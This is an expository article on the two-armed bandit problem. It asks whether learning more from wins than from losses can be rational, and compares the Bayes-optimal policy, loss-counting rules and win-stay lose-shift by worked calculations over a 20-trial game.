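# Is it rational to learn more from wins than from losses in a two-armed bandit? Win-stay lose-shift, evidence accumulators and the Bayes-optimal policy

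## What is a two-armed bandit, and what would make a bias in learning rational?

A two-armed bandit is a repeated choice between two options that pay off with unknown probabilities. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine with a lever. The player has a fixed number of pulls on two such machines (the arms) and wants as many payouts as possible. One arm is usually better, but the player can find out which only by pulling them, and each pull of the worse arm uses up one that could have gone to the better arm.

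The problem began in medical statistics, where each arm was a treatment and each pull a patient. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces it to a 1933 paper by Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale. The mathematician Robbins posed it again in 1952, apparently unaware of Thompson's work. Bradt and colleagues introduced the name in 1956 for a narrower problem, in which the player knows the two probabilities but not which arm has which, and proposed the now-standard version in the same paper. By then the problem was known to be difficult. The statistician Whittle recalled that it had so exhausted Allied analysts during the war that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

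Psychologists and neuroscientists now use the task to study how people and animals learn from reward. They often find that learners change their estimates more after a better-than-expected outcome than after a worse-than-expected one. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* describes this pattern across contexts and species. Losses carry information too, so learning less from them may be an error. Whether it is depends on how much reward the learner loses as a result and what else the learner could have done, both of which depend on the rules of the game.

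### The running case

In one version of the two-armed bandit, a player chooses one of two arms on each of 20 trials. The chosen arm pays 1 (a win) with its own probability and 0 (a loss) otherwise. Each arm's win probability is drawn separately before the game, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and then stays fixed. Correa, Griffiths and Daw (2024) used this game in *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* to survey simple strategies, partly because it is small enough for a computer to calculate a strategy's average reward exactly.

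The player knows in advance the number of trials, called the horizon, and the distribution from which the win probabilities are drawn, called the prior. Here the prior is uniform, so before the first pull the sensible guess for either arm's win probability is 1/2. Under this prior, both arms win more often than they lose in a quarter of games (a rich environment), and both lose more often than they win in another quarter (a poor environment). In the remaining half, one arm's win probability is above 1/2 and the other's is below.

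The player sees only the chosen arm's outcome. Some experiments also show what the other arm would have paid, which makes the problem much easier. Godara (2025) points out in *Bias or Optimality?* that a player who sees both outcomes gets the same information whichever arm they pick, so they may as well take the arm that looks better on every trial. When the player sees only the chosen arm's outcome, each choice provides both reward and information, and the arm that offers more of one may offer less of the other.

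A player's score can be judged against the scores from random choice and from perfect knowledge. A player who chooses at random scores 10 on average, because the average win probability is 1/2. Picking one arm blindly and staying with it gives the same average. A player who knows both probabilities, called the oracle, always takes the better arm. The larger of two uniform draws falls below x only if both draws do, which happens with probability x². Its density is therefore 2x, and its average is the integral of x · 2x from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. The oracle therefore scores 20 × 2/3 = 13.33 on average.

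So everything that skill can add lies between 10 and 13.33. Correa and colleagues rescale this range so that random choice scores 0 and the oracle scores 1:

normalised value = (expected reward − 10) / 3.33

A strategy that averages 12 wins per game has a normalised value of 0.6. One that always chooses the worse arm averages 6.67 wins and scores −1. A gap of 0.1 between two strategies is a third of a win per game, which is too small to detect in a single game. Even the oracle's total has a standard deviation of about five wins, mostly because the arms are much better in some games than in others. Comparing strategies therefore requires averages over a great many games.

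### A learner that corrects its errors

The standard model of learning in such tasks keeps one number per arm, an estimate Q of how often that arm wins. When the chosen arm pays r, the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The bracket is the prediction error, the outcome minus what the learner expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error by which the estimate changes. Psychologists call this update the delta rule or the Rescorla–Wagner model. Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025), in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, rearrange it as (1 − α)Q + αr, a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest outcome. The latest outcome gets almost no weight when α is near 0 and almost all of it when α is near 1. The rule's main attraction is that the learner has to store only the current estimate, not a list of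 past outcomes or a count of trials.

To let wins and losses weigh differently, give the rule two rates: α+ for positive prediction errors and α− for negative ones. In this game a win is always better than expected and a loss always worse, as long as Q lies strictly between 0 and 1, so learning more from pleasant surprises and learning more from wins come to the same thing. (They come apart in tasks with fines, where paying nothing can be a pleasant surprise.)

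Suppose an arm's estimate is 0.5, with α+ = 0.3 and α− = 0.1. A win raises it to 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.65. A loss lowers it to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.45. The table compares this learner with one that has equal rates and one that does not learn from losses.

| Outcomes on the arm, starting from Q = 0.5 | α+ = 0.2, α− = 0.2 | α+ = 0.3, α− = 0.1 | α+ = 0.3, α− = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
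| Loss | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Win, then loss | 0.48 | 0.585 | 0.65 |
| Loss, then win | 0.52 | 0.615 | 0.65 |

After one win and one loss, the estimate of the learner with equal rates is close to 0.5, shifted slightly towards whichever outcome came last, while that of the learner with unequal rates is well above 0.5 in either order.

Positivity bias means that α+ is greater than α−. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) define it this way in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, and so does Godara for the chosen arm. In the extreme case, α− = 0 and the estimate can rise but never fall. If the player keeps pulling an arm that wins one time in ten, its estimate will still approach 1, only more slowly than a good arm's would. Some models can reach the same extreme with a single bias parameter. In *Linking reinforcement learning, working memory, and choice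 dynamics to age and symptoms*, the learning rate after a negative error is (1 − bias)α, so a bias of 0 means equal learning from wins and losses, and a bias of 1 means no learning from losses.

Positivity bias is easily confused with optimistic starting estimates and with confirmation bias. A player who starts with Q = 0.9 for both arms is optimistic, but has no positivity bias if they then learn from wins and losses at the same rate. In experiments that show both arms' outcomes, confirmation bias means learning at a higher rate from wins on the chosen arm and from losses on the other arm. Lefebvre and colleagues note that positivity bias and confirmation bias produce identical updates when only the chosen arm's outcome is visible.

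The estimates still have to turn into a choice. Under softmax choice, the player picks arm 1 with probability

P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q1 − Q2)))

where β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and as β grows they take the higher-valued arm ever more reliably. Let the other arm's estimate stay at 0.5 in the example above. With β = 5, the win raises the chance of choosing the same arm again from 50% to 68%, while the loss lowers it to 44%. With β = 20 those figures become 95% and 27%.

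The formula depends only on the difference between the two estimates, so an error that inflates both by the same amount changes no choices. Because the player earns reward for picking the better arm, not for holding accurate beliefs, a distortion does harm only if it narrows or reverses the gap between the estimates.

### What "rational" can mean here

The strictest standard is Bayes-optimality. The Bayes-optimal policy is the rule that earns the most reward on average over the horizon, given the prior, however much computing it takes. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call the general idea perfect rationality, which means that at every moment the agent does whatever maximises its expected utility on the information it has so far. They add that this does not require omniscience. On the scale above, the oracle scores 1 because it is told which arm is better. The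 Bayes-optimal player has to find the better arm by pulling, so it must score less than 1. Part of any strategy's shortfall from the oracle is therefore unavoidable, because the strategy starts without knowing which arm is better.

Positivity bias fails this standard. Godara rewrites Bayesian updating from a uniform prior as the incremental rule above. In that form, the learning rates for wins and losses are equal, and both shrink as evidence builds up, so a learner whose two rates differ is misreading its evidence. A learner with equal, constant rates and softmax choice also fails, because its rates do not shrink and it sometimes picks, for no reason, the arm it thinks is worse. Nearly everyone fails this standard, since even for a game of 20 trials the optimal policy has to cover 8,855 combinations of wins and losses on the two arms. A computer does that easily, but nobody expects a rat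 or a student in a psychology laboratory to memorize the best choice for each one.

A weaker standard is to be the best strategy within a stated class. Russell and Subramanian call this bounded optimality, and they look for the best program that a given machine can run instead of the best action. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) defines the best program as the one with higher expected utility than any other in the class. By definition, some strategy in the class can always meet this standard, so it is fair to criticize a strategy that doesn't.

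A bias in learning can be rational by this standard. Bruckner and colleagues give the example of two arms that win 60% and 40% of the time, where a biased learner comes to value the better one at 0.7. Suppose that every strategy in the class uses softmax choice with β = 5. A player with the correct estimates, 0.6 and 0.4, takes the better arm on 73% of trials. A player who overestimates the better arm, with estimates of 0.7 and 0.4, takes it on 82% of trials and wins about a third of a point more over 20 trials if the estimates stay fixed.

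This argument assumes that β is fixed. A player with correct estimates and β = 7.5 would choose exactly as the biased one does, without believing anything false. Lefebvre and colleagues accept that an unbiased agent with less noise in its choices could do just as well as a biased one with more. Anyone who calls the bias rational on these grounds therefore needs to explain why the learner could not simply choose more carefully. Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that decisions may be irreducibly noisy, since people keep choosing noisily even when they can see both outcomes and have nothing to gain by exploring. That is a substantial claim about brains, and the case for calling the bias rational depends on it. Correa and colleagues similarly qualify their claim, calling a bias towards positive information rational "within this limited class of strategies".

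The last standard also counts the effort of running the strategy. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) define the best heuristic as the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the expected value that the time and mental effort it uses would have had elsewhere. Suppose a careful rule earns 12.6 wins per game and a crude one earns 12.2. If the careful rule's extra bookkeeping takes effort worth half a win, the crude rule is resource-rational, even though it could never be the best earner in a class that contains both. A learner with α− = 0 is an obvious candidate for this defence because it does nothing after a loss, but the effort it saves must be worth more than the reward it gives up.

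Working out which rule gives the best value for effort may be harder than playing the game well, but Lieder and Griffiths argue that players don't have to work it out, because evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly found a simple rule for them already. Whether that rule is a good one still depends on the prior, however. A rule shaped by evolution or experience in one environment may do poorly with arms whose win probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Bruckner and colleagues list mistaken assumptions about the environment as a source of learning biases, along with approximations that save effort.

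The penalty on demanding strategies is more worrying, because if it is high enough, almost any behaviour becomes resource-rational, including random choice. Lieder and Griffiths recommend that a researcher whose model does not match people's behaviour revise the assumed limits and penalties and try again. This is a reasonable way to find out how a mind works, and they present it as a method for building models, not as a new norm for judging people. As a defence of positivity bias, it would be circular unless the penalty were set independently of the behaviour being defended. Correa and colleagues base theirs on the length of the program needed to write a strategy down. This at least applies the same measure to every strategy, but it leaves out the resources needed to run the strategy, such as memory.

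## What does the Bayes-optimal player do with wins and losses?

The Bayes-optimal player bases each choice on five numbers: the wins and losses so far on each arm, and the number of trials left. It forms its beliefs about the arms from the wins and losses, and uses the number of trials left to judge how much expected immediate reward is worth giving up to learn more. The order of the outcomes makes no difference because each arm's win probability stays fixed throughout the game, whereas a delta-rule learner with equal learning rates for wins and losses gives recent outcomes more weight.

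### From a tally to an estimate

An arm with win probability p produces a particular sequence of w wins and l losses with probability p^w (1 − p)^l. Because the prior is uniform, Bayes' rule gives each possible p a weight proportional to p^w (1 − p)^l, which makes the player's belief a beta distribution. The chance that the next pull wins is the average of p under these weights:

∫ p^(w+1) (1 − p)^l dp / ∫ p^w (1 − p)^l dp

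Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the integral of p^a (1 − p)^b over that range is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. Almost everything cancels, leaving

estimate = (w + 1) / (w + l + 2)

The player starts as if it had seen one win and one loss on each arm, so its estimate for an untried arm is 1/2. One win raises this to 2/3, one loss lowers it to 1/3, and one of each brings it back to 1/2.

Swapping an arm's wins and losses turns an estimate of 0.6 into 0.4, so the formula gives wins and losses equal weight. Godara writes the same updating with equal, falling learning rates for wins and losses. If the optimal player reacts differently to wins and losses, the difference must come from how it chooses between the arms.

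### Working backwards from the last trial

On the last trial the player should simply take the arm with the higher estimate. On earlier trials a pull also changes the tally, which may change later choices. Let V(n) be the expected number of wins from the n trials still to come, given the current tallies and the best possible play. If arm 1's estimate is m, pulling it now is worth

m × [1 + V(n − 1) after a win] + (1 − m) × [V(n − 1) after a loss]

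The same expression gives the worth of pulling arm 2, and V(n) is the larger of the two. This formula for V(n) is the Bellman equation. Richard Bellman applied it to a bandit in 1956, although according to Jacko, the player in Bellman's version already knew one arm's win probability.

The equation defines the value of a game in terms of the values of games that are one trial shorter. With no trials left the value is 0, so the calculation can start at the end of the game and work back to the beginning, a method called backward induction. For very short games it can be done by hand.

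With two trials, the first pull wins half the time, whichever arm the player picks. After a win, that arm's estimate is 2/3 and the player pulls it again. After a loss, its estimate is 1/3, so the player switches to the untried arm, whose estimate is still 1/2. The expected number of wins is 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 13/12.

In a three-trial game, a win on the first trial gives that arm an estimate of 2/3. The player stays with it, and the second trial is worth 2/3 of an expected win. On the third trial the best estimate is 3/4 after another win and 1/2 after a loss, so the two remaining trials are worth 2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 4/3. After a loss on the first trial, the player switches to the other arm, and the remaining trials are worth 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1. The whole game is worth 1/2 + 1/2 × 4/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/3.

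With four trials, the Bayes-optimal player averages 73/36 wins over the last three if the first pull wins and 55/36 if it loses. The first pull wins with probability 1/2, so the expected total is 1/2 + (73/36 + 55/36)/2 = 41/18 wins.

| Trials | Random choice | Bayes-optimal | Oracle | Normalised value of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 13/12 = 1.083 | 1.333 | 0.25 |
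| 3 | 1.5 | 5/3 = 1.667 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 41/18 = 2.278 | 2.667 | 0.42 |

Even a perfect player gets less than half of the possible gain in a four-trial game, because they spend so much of the game finding out which arm is better.

### Why an untried arm can be worth more

The four-trial game is the shortest one in which exploring matters. Suppose the first arm has won once and lost once, and two trials remain. Its estimate is 1/2, the same as that of the untried arm, so a player who thinks only about the next trial has no reason to prefer either. Looking one trial further ahead breaks the tie:

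- Tried arm: 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/5 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1.05
- Untried arm: 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1.083

After a loss on either arm, the player can use the other, whose estimate is still 1/2, on the last trial. A win is more useful on the untried arm because it raises that arm's estimate to 2/3, whereas a win on the tried arm, which already has two outcomes, raises its estimate only to 3/5.

Yu (2011) proved a general version of this in *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions*. For a given estimate of an arm's average reward, the game is worth more when the player knows less about that arm. The extra value comes from being able to drop the arm if it turns out badly, so there is none on the last trial, when the player has no later choice to improve.

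### After a win, stay; after a loss, it depends

In every short game above, the player who has just won pulls the same arm again. This holds for any number of trials by the stay-on-a-winner theorem. If an arm is optimal now and it wins, it is also optimal on the next trial. Yu traces the result for win-or-lose arms to Bradt and colleagues' 1956 paper and to Berry's 1972 paper, *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit*, which proves it for arms whose win probabilities are independent under the prior. In Jacko's statement of the theorem, the winning arm is the only optimal choice on the next trial.

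The theorem rules out a case in which the player pulls an arm to learn about it, wins and then switches to the other arm. This result isn't obvious, because a win raises the player's estimate of the arm but also leaves less to learn about it, and the last example showed that an arm can be worth pulling for the information it provides.

The proof compares starting with arm 1 and starting with arm 2. If the player will pull each arm once over the next two trials, the order makes no difference, because the rewards and the information are the same on average. Starting with a given arm therefore has an advantage only if the player might want to pull that arm twice in a row. In the example with two trials left, repeating the tried arm is attractive after a win, when its estimate is 3/5 and the other arm's is 1/2. A win happens half the time, so the option to repeat is worth half of (3/5 − 1/2),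 or 0.05. For the untried arm, whose estimate after a win is 2/3, the option is worth half of (2/3 − 1/2), or 0.083. The difference of 0.033 is the gap between 1.05 and 1.083.

Suppose the theorem were false: arm 1 is at least as good as arm 2 now, but arm 2 would be strictly better after arm 1 wins. Arm 2 would also be better after arm 1 loses, since a loss only makes arm 1 look worse, so the option to repeat arm 1 would be worth nothing. Because arm 1 is still at least as good now, the option to repeat arm 2 must also be worth nothing. So if arm 2 were pulled and won, arm 1 would be at least as good on the following trial. But arm 1 compares better with arm 2 after its own win than after a win by arm 2, so it must also be at least as good after its own win, which contradicts the assumption.

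No matching theorem holds for switching after a loss. A win strengthens the case for the arm the player already preferred, while a loss weakens that case but may not reverse it. After two wins and then a loss on one arm, with one trial left, that arm's estimate is 3/5 and the untried arm's is 1/2, so the optimal player stays.

A longer game shows how many losses the player may sit through. Suppose that an eleven-trial game opens with five wins and then four losses, all on the same arm. The Bellman equation gives these values for the remaining trials:

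| Tally on the first arm | Trials left | Estimate | Worth of staying | Worth of trying the other arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wins, 1 loss | 5 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 3.52 |
| 5 wins, 2 losses | 4 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 2.56 |
| 5 wins, 3 losses | 3 | 0.60 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| 5 wins, 4 losses | 2 | 0.545 | 1.09 | 1.11 |

The player stays after three losses in a row and leaves after the fourth, although the first arm still has the higher estimate. Each loss lowers the estimate according to the same formula, but the choice changes only when the total evidence crosses a threshold, so an observer might wrongly conclude that the player ignores losses and then suddenly overreacts to one. Win-stay lose-shift makes the same choice as the optimal player after every win but would have left after the first loss.

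So a win never causes the optimal player to switch arms, but a loss sometimes does. This difference in choices requires no bias in the player's beliefs.

### With a distant horizon, losses count first

The threshold for leaving an arm depends on how many trials remain, since a longer game leaves more time to benefit from finding a better arm. In a very long game, the optimal player at first chooses between the arms mainly by their losses.

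The mathematician Frank Kelly proved this in 1981 for a slightly different game, which never ends and in which each reward counts for a little less than a reward one trial earlier. The discount factor is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each trial of delay, so a player with a factor near 1 is very patient. An optimal policy scores each arm separately and pulls the arm with the higher score, called the Gittins index. Kelly showed that as the discount factor approaches 1, this policy becomes a simple rule that pulls the arm with the fewest losses and, if the losses are equal, the one with the most wins. The result requires a condition on the prior, which the uniform prior meets.

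A patient enough player would therefore abandon an arm with nine wins and one loss for an arm it has never tried, even though the estimated win probability is 10/12, or 0.83, for the tried arm and only 0.5 for the untried one. With an almost unlimited future, a few extra losses now matter little compared with the benefit of finding an arm that almost never loses. The chance that an arm's win probability is very close to 1 therefore matters most.

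The beta distribution shows why a single loss reduces that chance so much. An untried arm has a 1% chance of a win probability above 0.99. The chance is about 0.5% for an arm with nine wins and one loss, and only 0.06% for an arm with two wins and one loss. In general, the chance that an arm's win probability lies within a small distance ε of 1 is roughly proportional to ε^(l+1), where l is the number of losses. Each loss adds a factor of ε, while wins change only the constant in front. As the player becomes more patient, ε shrinks and the number of losses outweighs the number of wins. The constant grows with the number of wins, which explains the tie-break.

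Kelly's result does not directly cover a game with a fixed number of trials. Berry conjectured in 1972 that, when many trials remain in such a game, the optimal choice depends only on the difference in losses between the arms. This closely resembles Kelly's result, but Jacko reports that Kelly saw no immediate link between the two statements and thought Berry's conjecture might need a condition on the prior.

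The player also should not choose by loss counts for the whole game. Always pulling the arm with fewer losses keeps the two counts nearly equal, so the player goes on using the worse arm indefinitely. If the arms win 90% and 70% of the time, the worse one loses three times as often per pull, so it gets a quarter of the pulls. Kelly described the optimal discounted policy as following the fewest-losses rule at first to gather information, then moving further and further away from it, and finally settling on one arm.

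Jacko's calculations for games of fixed length show how much the later stages matter. The table shows how many fewer wins each rule averages than always pulling the better arm. The combined rule uses the fewest-losses rule for about the first 15 of 60 trials, or the first 69 of 1,200, and then picks the arm with the higher estimate.

| Rule | Arms win 90% and 70%: 60 trials | 1,200 trials | Arms win 50% and 30%: 60 trials | 1,200 trials |
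|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal policy | 1.85 | 2.54 | 2.33 | 4.92 |
| Always the higher estimate | 3.82 | 74.3 | 2.74 | 36.2 |
| Always the fewest losses | 2.90 | 59.9 | 4.94 | 99.9 |
| Fewest losses, then the higher estimate | 1.82 | 3.70 | 2.55 | 7.26 |

A player who always takes the higher estimate does badly in the long game because it sometimes settles on the worse arm and never finds out, and one who always counts losses does badly because it never settles. Doing one and then the other comes close to the optimum in all four columns. It slightly beats the optimum in the first column, which is possible because the Bayes-optimal policy is the best on average over all pairs of win probabilities, not necessarily for each pair.

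This result counts against giving wins more weight. A learner who does so might still do well in a short game, but the most patient players begin by comparing losses and use wins only to break ties, which is nearly the opposite of counting only rewards.

### How long a game can a computer solve?

Computing the optimal policy is manageable with two arms, although textbooks often describe it as out of reach. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, gives the number of possible belief states as growing like h^(2n) for a game of h trials and n arms, and calls the calculation intractable. That is fair for ten arms, where the exponent is 20. With two arms the exponent is only 4, so doubling the length of the game multiplies the work by about 16.

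Jacko calls it a myth that the two-armed problem is intractable. In 1964, a programmer solved a discounted version, cut off at 25 trials, on a Univac computer with 54 kilobytes of memory. Later papers mostly stopped at 100 to 250 trials, and a 2017 paper estimated that about 3,500 would need the world's largest supercomputer. In 2019, Jacko's program solved a 4,000-trial game in a few days on an ordinary computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. It took a few minutes for 1,000 trials, under three seconds for 300, and about 4 milliseconds for 60.

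The limit on the number of trials depends on what the user wants to keep. Storing the best choice for every possible tally is feasible up to 1,440 trials, which means about 180 billion tallies. A user who needs only the value of the game or the best first choice can discard each stage of the calculation after using it, and can go up to 4,440 trials. For longer games, *Continuous-in-time Limit for Bayesian Bandits* (Zhu, Izzo and Ying, 2022) replaces the step-by-step recursion with a differential equation that the recursion approaches as the number of trials grows. The resulting policy is only approximately optimal, but the amount of computation it needs does not rise with the number of trials.

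The running example of 20 trials is therefore tiny by these standards. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, computed and plotted the optimal policy's average shortfall for two-armed games of up to 70 trials. For 20 trials, a little algebra gives a range that contains the optimum.

The upper end of the range comes from a player who sees what both arms would have paid on every trial and always takes the arm with the higher estimate. Under the uniform prior, after k outcomes on an arm, every number of wins from 0 to k is equally likely, and the larger of the two estimates averages 2/3 − 1/(6(k + 1)). On trial t the player has seen k = t − 1 outcomes from each arm, so the chance of winning is 2/3 − 1/(6t). Summing over 20 trials gives 13.33 − 0.60 = 12.73 expected wins. A player who sees only the chosen arm's outcome has less information and cannot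 win more on average.

The optimal policy must do at least as well as the crude plan of pulling each arm twice and then staying with whichever won more often, which sets the lower end. The four test pulls earn 2 wins on average. The same formula with k = 2 gives an 11/18 chance of winning each of the remaining 16 trials, for an expected total of 11.78 wins.

The Bayes-optimal player therefore averages between 11.78 and 12.73 wins over 20 trials, a normalised value between 0.53 and 0.82. It gets much closer to the oracle in longer games. Over 3,000 trials, according to Jacko, it averages about 5 fewer wins than the oracle, while random choice averages 500 fewer, so its normalised value is about 0.99.

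## How close does win-stay lose-shift come to the optimum?

A player who uses win-stay lose-shift needs to remember only which arm they pulled last and whether it won. The optimal player in a 20-trial game bases each choice on the whole tally of wins and losses, so comparing the two shows how much reward a player loses by remembering only the last trial.

### Robbins and the two coins

The rule comes from Herbert Robbins, a topologist who became a statistician. Lai and Siegmund (2018), in *Herbert Robbins*, trace the change to his wartime service in the US Navy, when he overheard two senior officers discussing how random scatter affects bomb impacts. His papers on the problem led a new statistics department in North Carolina to offer him a job, although he "knew nothing about statistics".

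Robbins, in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952), imagined two coins of unknown bias and a player who gets a dollar for every head. Under win-stay lose-shift, the player picks a coin at random, keeps it after heads and switches after tails. Robbins presented this only as an example of a possible rule, and showed that in the long run the player loses at most 17.2 cents per toss compared with always using the better coin. The worst case is a coin that never lands heads paired with one that lands heads 58.6% of the time. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can lose 50 cents per toss on average, when one coin always lands heads and the other never does. With those two coins, a player using win-stay lose-shift is on the good coin by the second toss and stays with it.

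### A chain with two states

Let q1 and q2 be the two arms' loss probabilities. A win-stay lose-shift player leaves arm 1 with probability q1 and arm 2 with probability q2. The next arm depends only on the current arm and chance, so the sequence of arms is a two-state Markov chain.

In the long run, the player must leave arm 1 as often as they leave arm 2. If x is the share of trials on arm 1, then x · q1 = (1 − x) · q2, which gives

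share of trials on arm 1 = q2 / (q1 + q2)

The player loses on arm 1 in a fraction x · q1 of all trials and on arm 2 in an equal fraction. The average reward per trial is therefore

long-run reward = 1 − 2q1q2 / (q1 + q2)

For arms that win 90% and 70% of the time, the loss probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3. The player spends three quarters of the trials on the better arm and wins 85% of the time, halfway between random choice (80%) and the oracle (90%).

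The fewest-losses rule, which the optimal player approximately follows early in a very long game, also gives the better arm three quarters of the trials. Jacko reports Kelly's observation that this rule is nearly the same as win-stay lose-shift. Win-stay lose-shift switches arms after each loss, so losses alternate between the arms and their loss counts never differ by more than one. The two rules can differ only when the loss counts are equal. The fewest-losses rule then picks the arm with more wins, while win-stay lose-shift switches after a loss whatever the other arm's record.

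### From the long run to 20 trials

Robbins did not average the reward over a prior, so the averages and totals below are a new calculation based on his chain. Under the uniform prior, q1 and q2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Averaging 2q1q2/(q1 + q2) over q2 alone gives

2q1 − 2q1² ln((1 + q1)/q1)

and averaging that over q1 gives (4/3)(1 − ln 2) = 0.409. The long-run reward is therefore 1 − 0.409 = 0.591 per trial, a normalised value of 0.545.

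A game of fixed length pays slightly less, because the player starts on a random arm and takes some time to settle into the long-run pattern. Let r be the chance of winning on the first trial, which is 1 − (q1 + q2)/2. This is below the long-run reward by

(q1 − q2)² / (2(q1 + q2))

Robbins's recursion multiplies the gap by d = 1 − q1 − q2 on each later trial. Adding up the gaps over T trials gives the total cost of the random start:

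(q1 − q2)² (1 − d^T) / (2(q1 + q2)²)

Without the d^T term, this shortfall averages (3 − 4 ln 2)/2 = 0.114 wins. Including the term for T = 20 reduces it to 0.113. The expected total is then 20 × 0.59086 − 0.113 = 11.70 wins, and the normalised value is (11.70 − 10)/3.33 = 0.511.

| Trials | Expected wins with win-stay lose-shift | Normalised value | Normalised value of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
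| 3 | 1.667 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2.256 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 11.70 | 0.51 | between 0.53 and 0.82 |
| 3,000 | 1,772 | 0.545 | about 0.99 |

Over 20 trials, win-stay lose-shift achieves about half the improvement over random choice that perfect knowledge of the arms would give. That is a lot for a rule that keeps no tally of past outcomes. In the program that Correa and colleagues found for this rule, the stored memory never changes, and each choice depends only on the previous action and its reward.

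Win-stay lose-shift is still easy to beat. The crude plan from the previous section, pulling each arm twice and then staying with whichever won more often, averages 11.78 wins. It does better than win-stay lose-shift in every game of 17 or more trials, even though the player learns nothing after the fourth pull.

### The first mistakes

In games of up to three trials, win-stay lose-shift is exactly optimal. The optimal player stays after a win and switches after a loss on the first trial. A player can otherwise lose with a trial still to play in only two ways: by winning and then losing on the same arm, or by losing once on each arm. In both cases, one trial remains and the arms have equal estimated chances of winning, so the choice makes no difference.

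The rule also makes the optimal choices on the first three trials of a four-trial game. After a win and then a loss on one arm, with two trials left, it switches to the untried arm, as the optimal player does, even though it doesn't take the value of information into account.

Win-stay lose-shift makes its first mistakes on the fourth trial, after either of two histories. In one, the player wins twice and then loses, all on the same arm. Switching then lowers the expected number of wins by 3/5 − 1/2 = 1/10. This history has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.

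In the other, the player loses on one arm, moves to the second, wins there and then loses. The second arm's estimate is 1/2, but the rule sends the player back to the first arm, whose estimate is only 1/3. This costs 1/6 of an expected win, and the history also has probability 1/12. The average cost of the two mistakes is

1/12 × 1/10 + 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/45 = 0.022 wins

which accounts for the whole difference between the optimal 2.278 wins and the rule's 2.256.

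In the first history the player forgets earlier wins on the current arm, and in the second they forget an earlier loss on the other one. Longer games give the player more to forget. One mistake can also lead to another, because staying after a win is guaranteed to be optimal only if the arm was already the right choice. Suppose the player leaves an arm with five wins and one loss, tries the other arm and wins. The new arm's estimate is 2/3 and the old arm's is 3/4, so if one trial remains the player should go back, but under win-stay lose-shift they stay.

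### Why a longer game doesn't help

The optimal player gets closer to the oracle as the game gets longer, but a player using win-stay lose-shift does not get past 0.545. This player uses only the most recent outcome, so after a thousand trials they have no more evidence to act on than after one. If the better arm wins 90% of the time, the player will abandon it about once in every ten pulls, however well it has done so far.

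For arms that win 90% and 70% of the time, the formulas above show that win-stay lose-shift falls short of the oracle by 3.1 wins over 60 trials and 60.1 over 1,200. In Jacko's calculations, the optimal policy falls short by 1.85 and 2.54. Win-stay lose-shift keeps sampling both arms, so an observer who recorded every outcome would eventually know which arm was better, but the player never uses that record.

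Robbins gave another rule that does use it. The player pulls each arm on certain trials fixed in advance, which become increasingly rare, and on all other trials pulls the arm with the higher average reward so far. For example, they could pull arm 1 on trials 1, 10, 100 and so on, and arm 2 on trials 2, 20, 200 and so on. The forced pulls eventually correct any mistake about which arm is better, and they take up a share of the game that shrinks toward zero, so the average reward approaches the oracle's. But the player has to keep a running average for each arm.

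How well could a player do with a small memory and a better rule? Cover and Hellman (1970), in *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, answered this for a player who knows the two win probabilities but not which arm has which. The player's memory can be in one of m states, and the rule for using it never changes. Win-stay lose-shift needs two states, one for each arm. Call the better arm's win probability p1 and the worse arm's p2, with loss probabilities q1 and q2. In the long run, the largest possible share of trials on the better arm is

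R^(m − 1) / (R^(m − 1) + 1)

where R is the larger of p1/p2 and q2/q1. This ratio measures how strongly the most informative single outcome can point to one arm over the other.

For arms that win 90% and 80% of the time, the ratio of win probabilities is only 1.125, but the worse arm loses twice as often, so R = 2. The limit is 2/3 with two states, 4/5 with three and 99.8% with ten. Win-stay lose-shift spends 0.2/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2/3 of its trials on the better arm, so no fixed two-state rule can beat it in the long run. It reaches the two-state limit whenever the two win probabilities add up to more than 1, because then R = q2/q1 and the limit for m = 2 is q2/(q1 + q2), which is the share of trials that win-stay lose-shift spends on the better arm.

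When the win probabilities add up to less than 1, wins are more informative than losses, and win-stay lose-shift is no longer the best use of two states. For arms that win 20% and 10% of the time, the limit is 2/3, but the rule achieves only 0.9/1.7 = 53%. Cover and Hellman show that a player can get as close to the limit as they like by keeping a favourite arm however often it loses, trying the other on rare, randomly chosen trials, and making that arm the new favourite if it wins. So with two poor arms and almost no memory, a player can do better by ignoring losses. However, the advantage appears only in a very long game, because the player so rarely tries the other arm.

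Extra memory helps less when the arms are hard to tell apart. With win probabilities of 50% and 50.1%, even a strategy with 500 memory states can choose the better arm on at most about 73% of trials.

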